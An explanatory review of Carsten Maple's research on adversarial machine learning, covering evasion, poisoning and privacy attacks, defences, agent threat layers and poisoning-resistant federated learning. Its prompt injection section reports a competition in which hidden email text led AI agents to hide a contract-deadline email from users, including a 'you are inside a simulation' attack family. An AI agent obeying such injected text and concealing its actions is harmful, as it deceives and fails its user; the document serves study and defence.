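# Carsten Maple's research on adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems

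## Maple's work and AI security as part of cyber security

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. Carsten Maple, Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering at the University of Warwick, has published more than 450 peer-reviewed papers on cyber security, and adversarial machine learning is a small part of that work. Other researchers led most of his papers on attacks against AI.

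Maple directs an Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research at Warwick, backed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and a public research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). He is also a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, and a principal investigator there on a $9 million project on trustworthy digital infrastructure. He is research innovation director of EDGE-AI, a national hub for AI that runs on or near the devices that collect the data, and leads on security and privacy for the £13 million Framework for Responsible AI in Finance and the £3 million Assurance and Insurance of AI project. A speaker biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival lists all these roles in the present tense, alongside a visiting post at Cambridge for 2025–2026. A biography from GASA, an anti-scam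 alliance, gives the same Cambridge dates and lists all the roles except the one on the assurance project. Plenitude Consulting's page *Carsten Maple* also lists him as senior technical adviser to the firm's AI assurance team.

### Training, and three ways to attack the result

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Suppose that a bank screens payments for fraud with a very small one. The detector looks at two facts about each payment: the amount *a*, in hundreds of pounds, and *n*, which is 1 if the customer has never paid this recipient before and 0 otherwise. It works out

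z = 0.4a + 1.5n − 4

and blocks the payment if z is above zero. The weights here are 0.4, 1.5 and −4. A real detector takes in far more facts and may have millions of weights, but this one is already big enough to attack.

Nobody at the bank picks the weights by hand. The bank gathers past payments, each with a label (fraud or genuine), starts from arbitrary weights and measures the error of the resulting scores with a loss function, L. The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight: how fast the error rises or falls as that weight changes. Training moves every weight a small step downhill,

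w(new) = w(old) − η∇L

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over the data until the error stops falling. What comes out is a set of numbers that did well on past payments. In a large model there is no written rule for what counts as fraud, and so nothing to inspect line by line.

Before asking whether such a model is secure, an analyst needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a criminal who controls a customer's account may want to move £900 out of it. The criminal may know the model's weights, or may only see which payments go through. The criminal can choose amounts and recipients but can't edit the bank's records. The model's security may depend on any of these details, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the attack.

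In an evasion attack, the criminal changes the input but not the model. A payment of £900 to a new recipient scores 3.6 + 1.5 − 4 = 1.1, and the detector blocks it. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the inputs is 0.4 for each £100 and 1.5 for a new recipient, so the easiest thing to change is whether the recipient is new. The criminal first sends the recipient £10, which passes easily, and then sends the £900, which now scores −0.4 and goes through. Attacks on image classifiers use the same calculation over thousands of pixels. The work on evasion that Maple has co-authored extends to a 2026 paper on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions through tools or machinery.

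A poisoning attack reaches the model earlier, through its training data. The criminal opens accounts at the bank and makes many payments to new recipients. Nobody disputes these payments, so the bank records them as genuine. When the bank next retrains the model, new recipients look safer than they are, and their weight falls from 1.5 to, say, 0.3. The £900 payment now scores −0.1 without any disguise.

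In the third class, the privacy attack, the attacker uses the model's outputs to learn about the people in the training data, without changing the payments or the records. Models often give more confident scores to examples they trained on, so someone who can see exact scores may be able to tell whether a particular customer's payments were in the bank's fraud file. In federated learning, where several banks train one model together by exchanging updates to its weights, an attacker can also read the updates, and Maple has co-authored defences for that setting. Publishing a model's weights creates a further problem because anyone can then retrain the model for harmful uses. Representation noising, another defence Maple co-authored, aims to prevent this.

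### The model inside a larger system

All of these attackers get in through something other than the model, such as a payment form, a customer record or a reporting tool. The papers in which Maple treats AI as a matter of cyber security start from this point. The attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can reach a system, covers the whole system.

Maple, Bradbury and colleagues (2019) set out a reference architecture for self-driving cars in *A Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Reference Architecture for Attack Surface Analysis*. A reference architecture is a general template of a system's components and the links between them, which an analyst fills in for a particular case. This one has four parts: the vehicle, the phones and other devices that people bring into it, the "edge" (roadside units, smart car parks) and the cloud. The vehicle alone has eleven components. Machine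 learning is used mainly in one of them, data analysis. Adversarial machine learning is one of three example attacks on that component, along with stealing the analysis and sending an input that traps the software in an endless loop. For adversarial machine learning, they cite an experiment in which an object detector mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun.

The method has five steps. The analyst states the attacker's goal, identifies the final component the attacker must compromise, lists the entry points, traces the paths from entry point to target, and cuts the paths that the attacker lacks the skill, equipment or access to follow. The remaining paths form an attack tree. Maple, Bradbury and colleagues tried the method on a driverless valet-parking service that Dominic and colleagues had analysed in 2016. They recovered five threats from the earlier analysis, found three more by following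 the links to the car park and the cloud, and found another two after adding components such as the car park's power supply and indoor positioning. In one of the new threats, a rogue device poses as the car park's roadside unit and intercepts communications between the car and the cloud.

Several of the ten feed the driving software false data, through a forged satellite signal, a tampered map or a blinded range sensor. None uses a crafted input like the turtle. The trees show possible routes but not how likely they are. An analyst can learn from the tree that an attacker could reach the vision model, but not how often the model would then fail. Maple, Bradbury and colleagues assumed that a separate threat-modelling exercise would supply the attacker's goals and abilities. They did the analysis by hand and left to future work how risk changes as a car moves through different surroundings.

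How far a failure spreads is the subject of Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2024), in *AI Security and Cyber Risk in IoT Systems*, a paper on the Internet of Things (networked devices such as sensors, cameras and factory controllers) with Maple as third author. They draw a system as a graph in which an arrow from one component to another means that the second relies on the first for data or a service. Each component v then gets a dependency index,

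fd(v) = Σ fd(u) × φ(v)

where the sum runs over the components u that v reaches directly, and φ is 1 if the connection exists and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the largest index in the system gives a share between 0 and 1, with 1 as the worst case.

As written, the sum has no starting value, so a component with nothing beyond it scores 0, and so does everything before it. If each component also counts itself as 1, the index becomes a count of the components that a failure can reach, which matches the paper's description in words. In the paper's example of a packing line, a light sensor detects items on a conveyor belt, a controller passes the readings on, and a cloud dashboard uses them to tune the packing. With the correction, the sensor scores 3 because an attacker who takes it over can disrupt all three components. The controller scores 2 and the dashboard 1. Expressed as shares, the three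 scores are 1, two thirds and one third.

The index helps in deciding what to protect first, but it measures only reach. A bank's fraud detector would get the same index whether an evasion attack on it worked one time in two or one time in a million. Radanliev and colleagues describe attacks on AI, such as manipulating a home security camera's input so that it overlooks an intruder, or tainting the data a health model learns from. They call for risk assessments that cover dependence on algorithms as well as on hardware and data flows, but their equations have no term for that dependence. Their test data, a collection of simulated network traffic called BoT-IoT, covers attacks on devices and networks, such as denial of service, keylogging and data theft, but not attacks on what a model has learned.

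Likely losses are even harder to estimate. Radanliev and colleagues start from the standard definition of risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage, but they lack the probabilities. They concede that they do not have the data needed to use their model. Published estimates of the damage from cyber risk in general are also imprecise. One that they cite ranges from $400 billion to $575 billion, and another from $400 billion to over $2 trillion. Over nearly five years they interviewed 43 security experts at Cisco, the network equipment company, which also co-funded the research. From this work they produced a plan for collecting the missing data from eight kinds of source, including insurance claims, and a stopgap in which assessors score each vulnerability from 0 to 3 by how easy it is to exploit.

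In *The AI Revolution*, Maple, Szpruch and colleagues (2023) surveyed AI in finance, with contributions from staff of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. They quote a survey by the regulator and the Bank of England, which found that 72% of responding firms were using or developing machine learning by 2022. Most of the risks they describe don't involve an attacker: a loan to someone who can't repay, biased credit scores, customer data that firms collect without proper consent. They also warn of systemic risk. If many firms train similar models on similar data, their traders may all move together and destabilise the market, although the authors say that evidence for this is limited so far.

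The report lists fraud detection and the filtering of phishing emails among the benefits of AI, but does not consider that a fraudster might evade or poison the detector. The worry about similar models applies here too. Inputs that fool one model often fool others with similar training, so a trick that works at one bank may work at several. The report also says that federated learning can train models on user data without compromising privacy, but this is true only if nobody can learn much from the model updates.

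### What a patch can fix

The case for treating AI security as ordinary cyber security is strongest where the attacker has to break in. Maple, Bradbury and colleagues describe an attack on Tesla cars by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers set up a wireless hotspot with the same name as one the car trusted and a stronger signal. The car connected and opened a web page, and flaws in its browser let the researchers run their own code. They then raised their privileges, found firmware update instructions in the car's storage, installed their own firmware and gained the ability to send and block messages on the car's internal network. Tesla isolated the browser, separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of other programs, and required signed code. Each fix blocked a step of the attack, and an engineer could check that it did. Tesla sent the fixes to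 cars over the air within two weeks.

In the fraud detector example, by comparison, the criminal who sent £10 and then £900 used the payment form as any customer would, and no access control failed. If the bank responds by raising the constant in the formula from −4 to −3.5, the £900 payment scores 0.1 and the detector blocks it. But the ceiling for payments to known recipients drops from £1,000 to £875, and for new recipients from £625 to £500. The detector then stops some genuine customers' payments, while the criminal can still get £870 through. Retraining a large model has the same drawback, but it is harder to see because retraining shifts decisions everywhere and nobody can list the bad inputs that remain.

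Maple and his co-authors partly recognise this. Radanliev and colleagues write that threats specific to AI "necessitate a novel approach to cybersecurity", one that departs from traditional risk management, and they warn that AI-based defences may introduce new vulnerabilities. They do not discuss what it would mean to patch a model. They describe incident response in the conventional way, with the eradication phase ending when the system is no longer vulnerable to the threat, but a fraud detector may never reach that state. Their 0-to-3 scale is also an awkward fit for learned weaknesses. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it remotely, with few privileges, and if no patch exists. A learned weakness in a public-facing model tends to meet all of these conditions, so it would stay near the top of the scale more or less permanently, and its score would be little help in setting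 priorities.

Still, unpatchable flaws existed before machine learning. The same paper mentions baby monitors with default passwords that the owner cannot change, and design faults that persisted through two decades of computer chips. Security engineers deal with such parts by limiting what depends on them, and the system view is useful for this. Maple, Bradbury and colleagues recommend isolating critical components and having components cross-check one another, but they caution that an attacker who controls two of them may defeat the check. Maple, Szpruch and colleagues want people to stay involved in decisions, partly to catch a model's false alarms and misses, and they want each model reviewed from development through to use. They also want regulators to cover algorithm suppliers as well as banks.

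For the fraud detector, this could mean a daily transfer limit that no score can override, tight control over which records enter the training set, and staff who check a sample of payments. The sample has to include payments that the model passed, because a successful evasion attack gets a low score and would not appear among the blocked ones. Some loss will remain, and Radanliev and colleagues allow for that too. When further defence costs more than it saves, they say, a firm can accept the risk and prepare to respond, or insure against it. But an insurer would want to know how often attacks on the detector succeed, and a map of components does not show that, so someone has to attack the model and count the successes.

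## Evasion attacks, from image classifiers to AI agents

For more than a decade, researchers have attacked image classifiers and measured how often the attacks succeed. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, review that work and ask how far it applies to AI agents. Petar Radanliev of the University of Oxford is the lead author. The paper's account of attacks on classifiers is considerably stronger than its framework for attacks on agents, because it rests on years of experiments, while controlled experiments on agents are scarce.

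### Two ways to fool a classifier

The fast gradient sign method is training in reverse: it holds the weights still and adjusts the input to make the error larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it in one line:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, L is the loss for the correct answer, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every feature moves up or down by the same amount, ε.

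Suppose a classifier multiplies three features by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. The input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.10 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.09, so the output is "yes". If that is correct, the loss grows as the score falls, so the attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight. Moving each feature by ε = 0.1 changes the input to (0.1, 0.2, 0). The score becomes 0.05 − 0.06 + 0 = −0.01, which changes the output to "no".

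The score fell by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2). For a fixed ε, that sum grows with the number of features, so images are especially vulnerable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each number by 0.01 can shift the score by about 15, although no single pixel looks different. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because most of the changes it causes cancel out.

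Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white. A network that normally got about 1% of digits wrong got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a linear classifier like the one above, no other change within the same limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. That explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

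Radanliev and colleagues ran the method on MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, using one photograph of a Labrador. The model's top answer changed at ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, but one photograph can't give a success rate. They also write that a change of 8/255 per pixel can push accuracy close to chance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where chance would be 0.1%. But the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of 63–69% for this attack on ImageNet, which leaves about a third of the answers right.

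The fast method makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an attack that does. It looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and f is a penalty that disappears once the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The constant c balances the two goals. If c is too small, the search barely touches the image and fails; if it is too large, the search changes more than it needs to. The attacker therefore repeats the search with different values of c, taking many small steps each time. For the three-feature classifier, the shortest route to the boundary moves each feature in proportion to its weight, by −0.118, +0.071 and −0.047. The length of this change is 0.146, compared with 0.173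 for the fast method's.

Radanliev and colleagues tested this attack more thoroughly. They attacked a small network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, using 1,000 digits and choosing a wrong answer for each in advance. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The average change had a length of 1.73, about the same as switching three pixels from black to white, but the attack can spread the change over all 784 pixels. When they required the network to favor the wrong answer by a wide margin, the average rose to 3.21 and some changes became faintly visible.

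Both attacks need the model's gradients, and computing those requires its weights. An attacker who lacks the weights can train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting images to the real target. Radanliev and colleagues say such transfers often succeed 60–80% of the time against image classifiers. In one example, the rate fell from 68% to below 40% when the target was trained on a slightly different set of images.

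### Three defences

Adversarial training adds the attacker to the training process. In place of the ordinary average error, the trainer solves a min-max problem:

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(w; x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

For each example x with correct answer y, the inner step finds the most damaging change within the limit. The outer step then picks the weights w that give the lowest average error, E, on these worst cases. With ε = 0.1, the three-feature classifier fails on the example input because an attacker can lower its score of 0.09 by 0.1. With weights of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1, the input scores 0.12 and the attacker can lower that by at most 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the answer stays yes.

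In the MNIST experiment, adversarial training cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with a known attack, and the model may remain vulnerable to more thorough attacks. The gains also shrink on harder tasks. Radanliev and colleagues report that accuracy under attack was about 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and below 20% on ImageNet with the same limit on pixel changes.

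Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, up to a certain size of change. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies (more than half) get the winning answer, then no change shorter than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, about 72% of noisy copies of the example input score above zero, and the guarantee reaches 0.25 × 0.584 = 0.146. That is exactly the length of the smallest successful change, because for a linear classifier the guarantee is as tight as it can be.

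The method is slow because each decision takes many runs of the model, and Radanliev and colleagues note that few systems use it in practice. The guarantee also covers only small changes. The researchers point out that a network that resists pixel noise may still misread an image rotated by two degrees, since the rotation alters a great many pixels at once.

Defensive distillation looked better than either for a while. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network on the ordinary labels and then a second, of the same design, on the first one's probabilities. Classifiers use a function called softmax to turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. During training, Papernot and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, which spread the probabilities more evenly across the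 classes. The defense cut the success rate of the attack they tested from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

They attributed the defence's success to a fall in the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Without the division, the second network's logits are so large that softmax gives probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1. If one logit leads another by 70, the slope of the probability is around 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to guide an attacker who follows the gradient. But the input may be just as close to the boundary between "yes" and "no" as before.

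Eight months later, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced their chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own attack, published the following month, works on the logits directly and succeeded on every image they tried. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also get past distillation. The 0.45% figure reflected the attacks of 2015, and a new defence's score means little until someone who knows how the defence works has tried to break it.

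### Attacks on agents

A classifier only gives an answer, whereas an agent acts on its answer, sees what happens and acts again. Radanliev and colleagues divide an agent into a perceptual layer that takes in its surroundings, a cognitive layer that interprets them and makes plans, and an executive layer that carries out the plans.

For a self-driving car, a perceptual attack could use a few stickers to make the vision system read a stop sign as a 45 km/h speed limit. A cognitive attack could corrupt the feedback the car's software learns from, so that it learns to favour speed over caution. An executive attack could use malicious software between the planner and the brakes to alter commands.

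An error in one layer can pass to the next without further action by the attacker. Once the car has misread the sign, its model of the road contains no stop. The planner therefore keeps the car moving and the controls carry out the plan, so every part after the camera has worked correctly. The car is now in the middle of the junction, where it should never have been, and its next observations come from there. Its memory may also still hold the false speed limit. A limit on pixel changes is a poor guide to these later effects, so Radanliev and colleagues want tests that measure how far an agent's behaviour drifts over many steps.

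They conclude that no single defence covers all three layers. Adversarial training may help the camera read the sign, but it can't stop someone from altering the brake command. A check on commands may catch that change, but it wouldn't flag 45 km/h as an abnormal speed. They recommend combining robust perception with checks on the agent's plans and controls on its actions, in line with the system view in Maple's earlier work on vehicles.

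The reasoning is persuasive, but the paper's evidence for it comes almost entirely from the first layer. Radanliev and colleagues describe the cognitive and executive threats as "hypotheses grounded in architectural properties". Their original experiments are the two attacks on image classifiers described above. They tested no defences themselves, and their comparison of six defences uses figures adapted from earlier studies, all on image datasets. Those figures can show that each defence has gaps at the perception layer, but not how it would perform at the other layers.

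Even for image classifiers, the comparison is shaky. It gives results for distillation on MNIST, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and smoothing on ImageNet, so a reader can't rank the three defences. It lists 60% accuracy for distillation under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which beat distilled networks every time in the paper that introduced it. A limit on how much the attack could change each image might explain the difference, but the comparison gives none. Its sources also include papers on blockchain, cyber loss data and technology forecasting, which are unlikely to contain such figures.

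The literature review is more systematic. Two people independently coded each study for the type of attack, the defence and other features, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, 0.87 would mean that they agreed on 93.5% of items. The final qualitative review includes 78 studies, and the quantitative review includes 52.

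The paper's record counts don't add up. Its searches found 612 records in databases and 48 through Google Scholar and preprint servers, 660 in all. Removing 312 duplicates should have left 348, but the paper reports screening 300. The difference is 48, the same as the number found through Google Scholar and preprint servers. This may be only a reporting error. If those records were dropped, the loss could matter most for agents, since new work on them often appears first as preprints. There was little published work on attacks against agents anyway. A separate search in October 2025 found 101 records on attacks against agentic AI, compared with 973 on attacks against AI in general.

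### Prompt injection

The cognitive layer has had at least one large test. An agent built on a language model receives its user's instructions as text and also reads emails, web pages and files as text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. The agent reads the words correctly but makes a mistake in deciding whose instructions to obey, so the attack belongs mostly to the cognitive layer, although the harm comes when the agent acts.

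*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with prize money, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains text written by the attacker. The attacker wins if the agent marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply.

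Of the participants' 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 4.82% for agents that call software tools, 3.13% for those that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from late 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a similar overall rate, with over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

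Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, they worked 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

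Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

The results confirm the cognitive threat for this one kind of attack. They also support Radanliev and colleagues' position on defence. Because the same attacks worked on models from different companies, Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about its actions, as well as for better training. The framework's slower threats, such as corrupting an agent's goals over many steps, have not yet been tested at this scale.

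### Detecting synthetic faces

An impostor can also try to fool an identity check with an entirely artificial face. Most detectors learn from examples of real and synthetic faces, so they may miss faces from generators not represented in their training data. Sabel and Johansson (2021), in *On the Robustness and Generalizability of Face Synthesis Detection Methods*, found that in general no method worked well on images from new sources unless they first retrained it on images from those sources. Such retraining is hard when a forger keeps the generator private.

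Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Data-agnostic face image synthesis detection using Bayesian CNNs*, with Maple as a co-author, trained a detector on real faces only. It learns what real faces look like and treats anything that fits poorly as synthetic. Three layers of filters pick out fine detail, such as odd wrinkles or uneven ears. Two further layers are Bayesian, meaning that each weight has a probability distribution in place of a single value. The output f(w, x) is high for images that resemble the training faces, and the detector accepts an image as real if

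f(w, x) > γ

Leyva and colleagues set the threshold γ by hand after looking at the outputs. They had to choose it again for every run because the weights start from random values, so the outputs differ between runs. They leave an automatic rule to future work.

They tested the detector on two collections of real faces, FFHQ and CelebA, and on fakes from generators that were not used in its training. The three rival detectors had an advantage because each was trained on fakes from the same generator it was tested on. All the detectors had 80% of the real images for training. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for random guessing when real and fake faces are equally common.

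| Generator | New detector, FFHQ | Best rival, FFHQ | New detector, CelebA | Best rival, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.843 | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.793 | 0.732 | 0.812 | 0.791 |
| DDPM | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.805 |
| InsGen | 0.771 | 0.802 | not reported | not reported |

The new detector did best on both versions of StyleGAN and came close on the other two generators, a good result for a system trained without any fakes. Its scores are still modest, and they depend on having plenty of real faces to train on. With only 20% of the FFHQ images for training, it scored between 0.55 and 0.63.

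The detector is also easy to disrupt. Heavy blurring reduced its performance almost to chance, and shrinking the images to a half or a quarter of their size had a similarly drastic effect, because both remove the small flaws it relies on. JPEG compression did less harm. Leyva and colleagues did not try gradient attacks, but a forger might not need one, because a small or blurred photograph could be enough unless the identity check requires a sharp one.

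## Poisoning and privacy attacks on shared data and models

Banks could build a better fraud detector by pooling their customers' payment records, but privacy law and competition usually stop them. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while each bank keeps its own records. In each round, a central server sends every bank the model's current weights. Each bank trains the model briefly on its own records and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

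The averaging step is easy to poison. Suppose nine honest banks propose changing a weight by +1 and a criminal inside the tenth sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the weight moves the wrong way. A server that can read the updates can use a simple defence called the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The remaining eight values average +1.

But anyone who can read an update may be able to work out the data behind it. Suppose a bank computes its update to the fraud detector z = 0.4a + 1.5n − 4 from a single genuine payment of £900 to a new recipient. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no answers, the gradient is the model's error multiplied by the input. The model gives this payment a 75% chance of being fraud when the right answer is 0, so the error is 0.75 and the gradient for the three weights is 0.75 × (9, 1, 1), or (6.75, 0.75,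 0.75). Dividing the first number by the third gives 9, which is the payment in hundreds of pounds.

Individual payments are harder to recover from updates based on many payments, but attacks on large models work too. In *FheFL*, Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues (2023) used a known attack to reconstruct training images from an image classifier's gradients. If the banks encrypt their updates, the server can't reconstruct their data this way, but it can't see the −20 either. Maple has co-authored several schemes intended to solve both problems at once.

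### One server and encrypted updates

FheFL relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted answer. In simplified form, a user with secret key s encrypts the number x as

c = a·s + x + e

where a is public and e is a small random error that makes s hard to work out. Let a be 5 and ignore e. A user with key 7 encrypts 3 as 38, and a user with key 4 encrypts 2 as 22. The server adds these to get 60. If it knows that the keys add up to 11, it can subtract 5 × 11 and get 5, the sum of the two numbers, without learning either one.

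The users can reveal the sum of their keys without revealing the keys. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one user adds to their key and the other subtracts. If two users have keys 7 and 4 and their mask is 100, the first sends 107 and the second sends −96. The server adds these numbers, the masks cancel, and it gets 11.

To limit poisoning, the server computes the squared length d of each encrypted update (the sum of the squares of its entries). It then gives each user u a "non-poisoning rate",

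p(u) = (1 − d(u)/Σd) / (U − 1)

where U is the number of users and Σd is the total of all the squared lengths. The rates add up to 1, and longer updates get lower ones. The server decrypts only the total Σd, so each user's rate stays encrypted. It multiplies each encrypted update by its encrypted rate, adds the results and decrypts the sum. In the ten-bank example, each honest update has a squared length of 1 and the criminal's has 400. The criminal's rate is therefore 0.2% and each honest bank's is 11.1%, which brings the combined update to +0.95.

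The sum of the keys can decrypt the total because every encrypted number uses the same a. Multiplying encrypted numbers replaces a with a value that depends on the user's own data, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues don't explain in their published description how the sum of the keys can still decrypt the total.

They tested the weighting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The server picked ten of the 100 users for each round. Attackers swapped two labels in their own data, such as "cat" and "dog", and trained on the result. The figures below are for tests with 20% of users as attackers. Attack success is how often the model gave the wrong label the attackers wanted.

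| Dataset | Accuracy, FheFL | Accuracy, plain averaging | Attack success, FheFL | Attack success, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.32% | 84.54% | 1.78% | 12.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 80.15% | 4.24% | 22.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.85% | 46.78% | 2.34% | 62.35% |

FheFL also beat the trimmed mean and two other standard defences. Without attackers, it scored 78.28% on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell by 25 points when attackers swapped two of the 100 labels. The drop is oddly large, since the swap should affect only about 2% of the test images, and the paper does not explain it.

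All of these tests used unencrypted updates. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that with 100 users, encryption lowers accuracy by a further 2.7%, or by 6.5% with faster settings. The server took about 30 seconds to combine ten encrypted updates, and each user sent less than 3 MB per round. The overhead is low partly because FheFL encrypts only about 8,000 numbers per update, while the CIFAR-100 model has 9.5 million weights. The researchers chose the numbers nearest the input layer because hiding those was the most effective way to prevent image reconstruction. They did not test whether a different privacy attack could exploit the unencrypted 99.9%.

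The weighting also has a weakness that label swapping doesn't expose. If two of the ten banks send −20, each inflates the total that the server compares the other with. Each then keeps a rate of 5.6%, and the combined update is −1.36. Rahulamathavan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, which covers only attackers who train on false data. They did not test attackers who know the formula and adapt to it.

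They assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can. Users may collude with it, as long as at least two don't. If only one user didn't collude, the server could subtract everyone else's updates from the total to recover that user's update. They also assume that no more than 20% of users are attackers, citing Google's Gboard phone keyboard, where controlling even a small share of users would mean taking over a great many phones. In a group of ten banks, three compromised members would exceed the limit.

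### Two servers and secret shares

Mbonu, Maple and colleagues (2025), in *A Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving, and Poisoning Attack-Resilient Federated Learning Framework*, use additive secret sharing to avoid heavy encryption. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the real value, and sends one to each of two servers. Suppose one participant splits an update of 7 into 12 and −5, and another splits an update of 3 into −4 and 7. Server A adds 12 and −4 to get 8, and Server B adds −5 and 7 to get 2. The two totals add up to 10, the correct sum, and neither server has received either participant's actual update.

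To filter out poison, the servers work out how far each update lies from the average. They find the median distance M and the median deviation from it, M_d, and drop every update whose distance exceeds

τ = M + C·M_d

where C is a positive constant. In the ten-bank example, the average is −1.1, so the honest updates are 2.1 away from it and the criminal's is 18.9 away. The median is 2.1 and the median deviation is 0, so the filter removes the −20 and the rest average +1. It would also remove two such updates, which FheFL's weighting can't handle. The servers then average the shares of the remaining participants, giving more weight to those with more data.

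Mbonu and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom 10% to 40% were attackers. They tried five attacks, including swapped labels, updates with reversed signs, and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Accuracy stayed above 60% in every case. Without attackers, the framework was about as accurate as plain averaging, and it was no slower with up to 200 participants. But none of the five attacks adapted to the filter. An attacker who could estimate τ might keep every update just below it, and if 40% of participants did this together, they could shift the average substantially.

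The framework assumes that nobody colludes, but even then the filter as published undoes the secret sharing, because each server can recover every participant's full update without breaking any rule. To measure distances, the servers first exchange their totals, 8 and 2, and each computes half the average update, which is 2.5. Server B then sends server A half of each of its shares, minus 2.5. For the second participant, whose share at server B is 7, it sends 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. Server A can add back the 2.5 and double the result to get 7, then add its own share of −4 to get the participant's update, 3.

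Researchers have found similar leaks in earlier two-server schemes. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, list LSFL, from which Mbonu and colleagues adapted their filter, among the schemes that leak private data. They also analysed ShieldFL, which adds the same random noise to every update before comparing them, and found that one compromised participant could be enough to expose everyone else's gradients.

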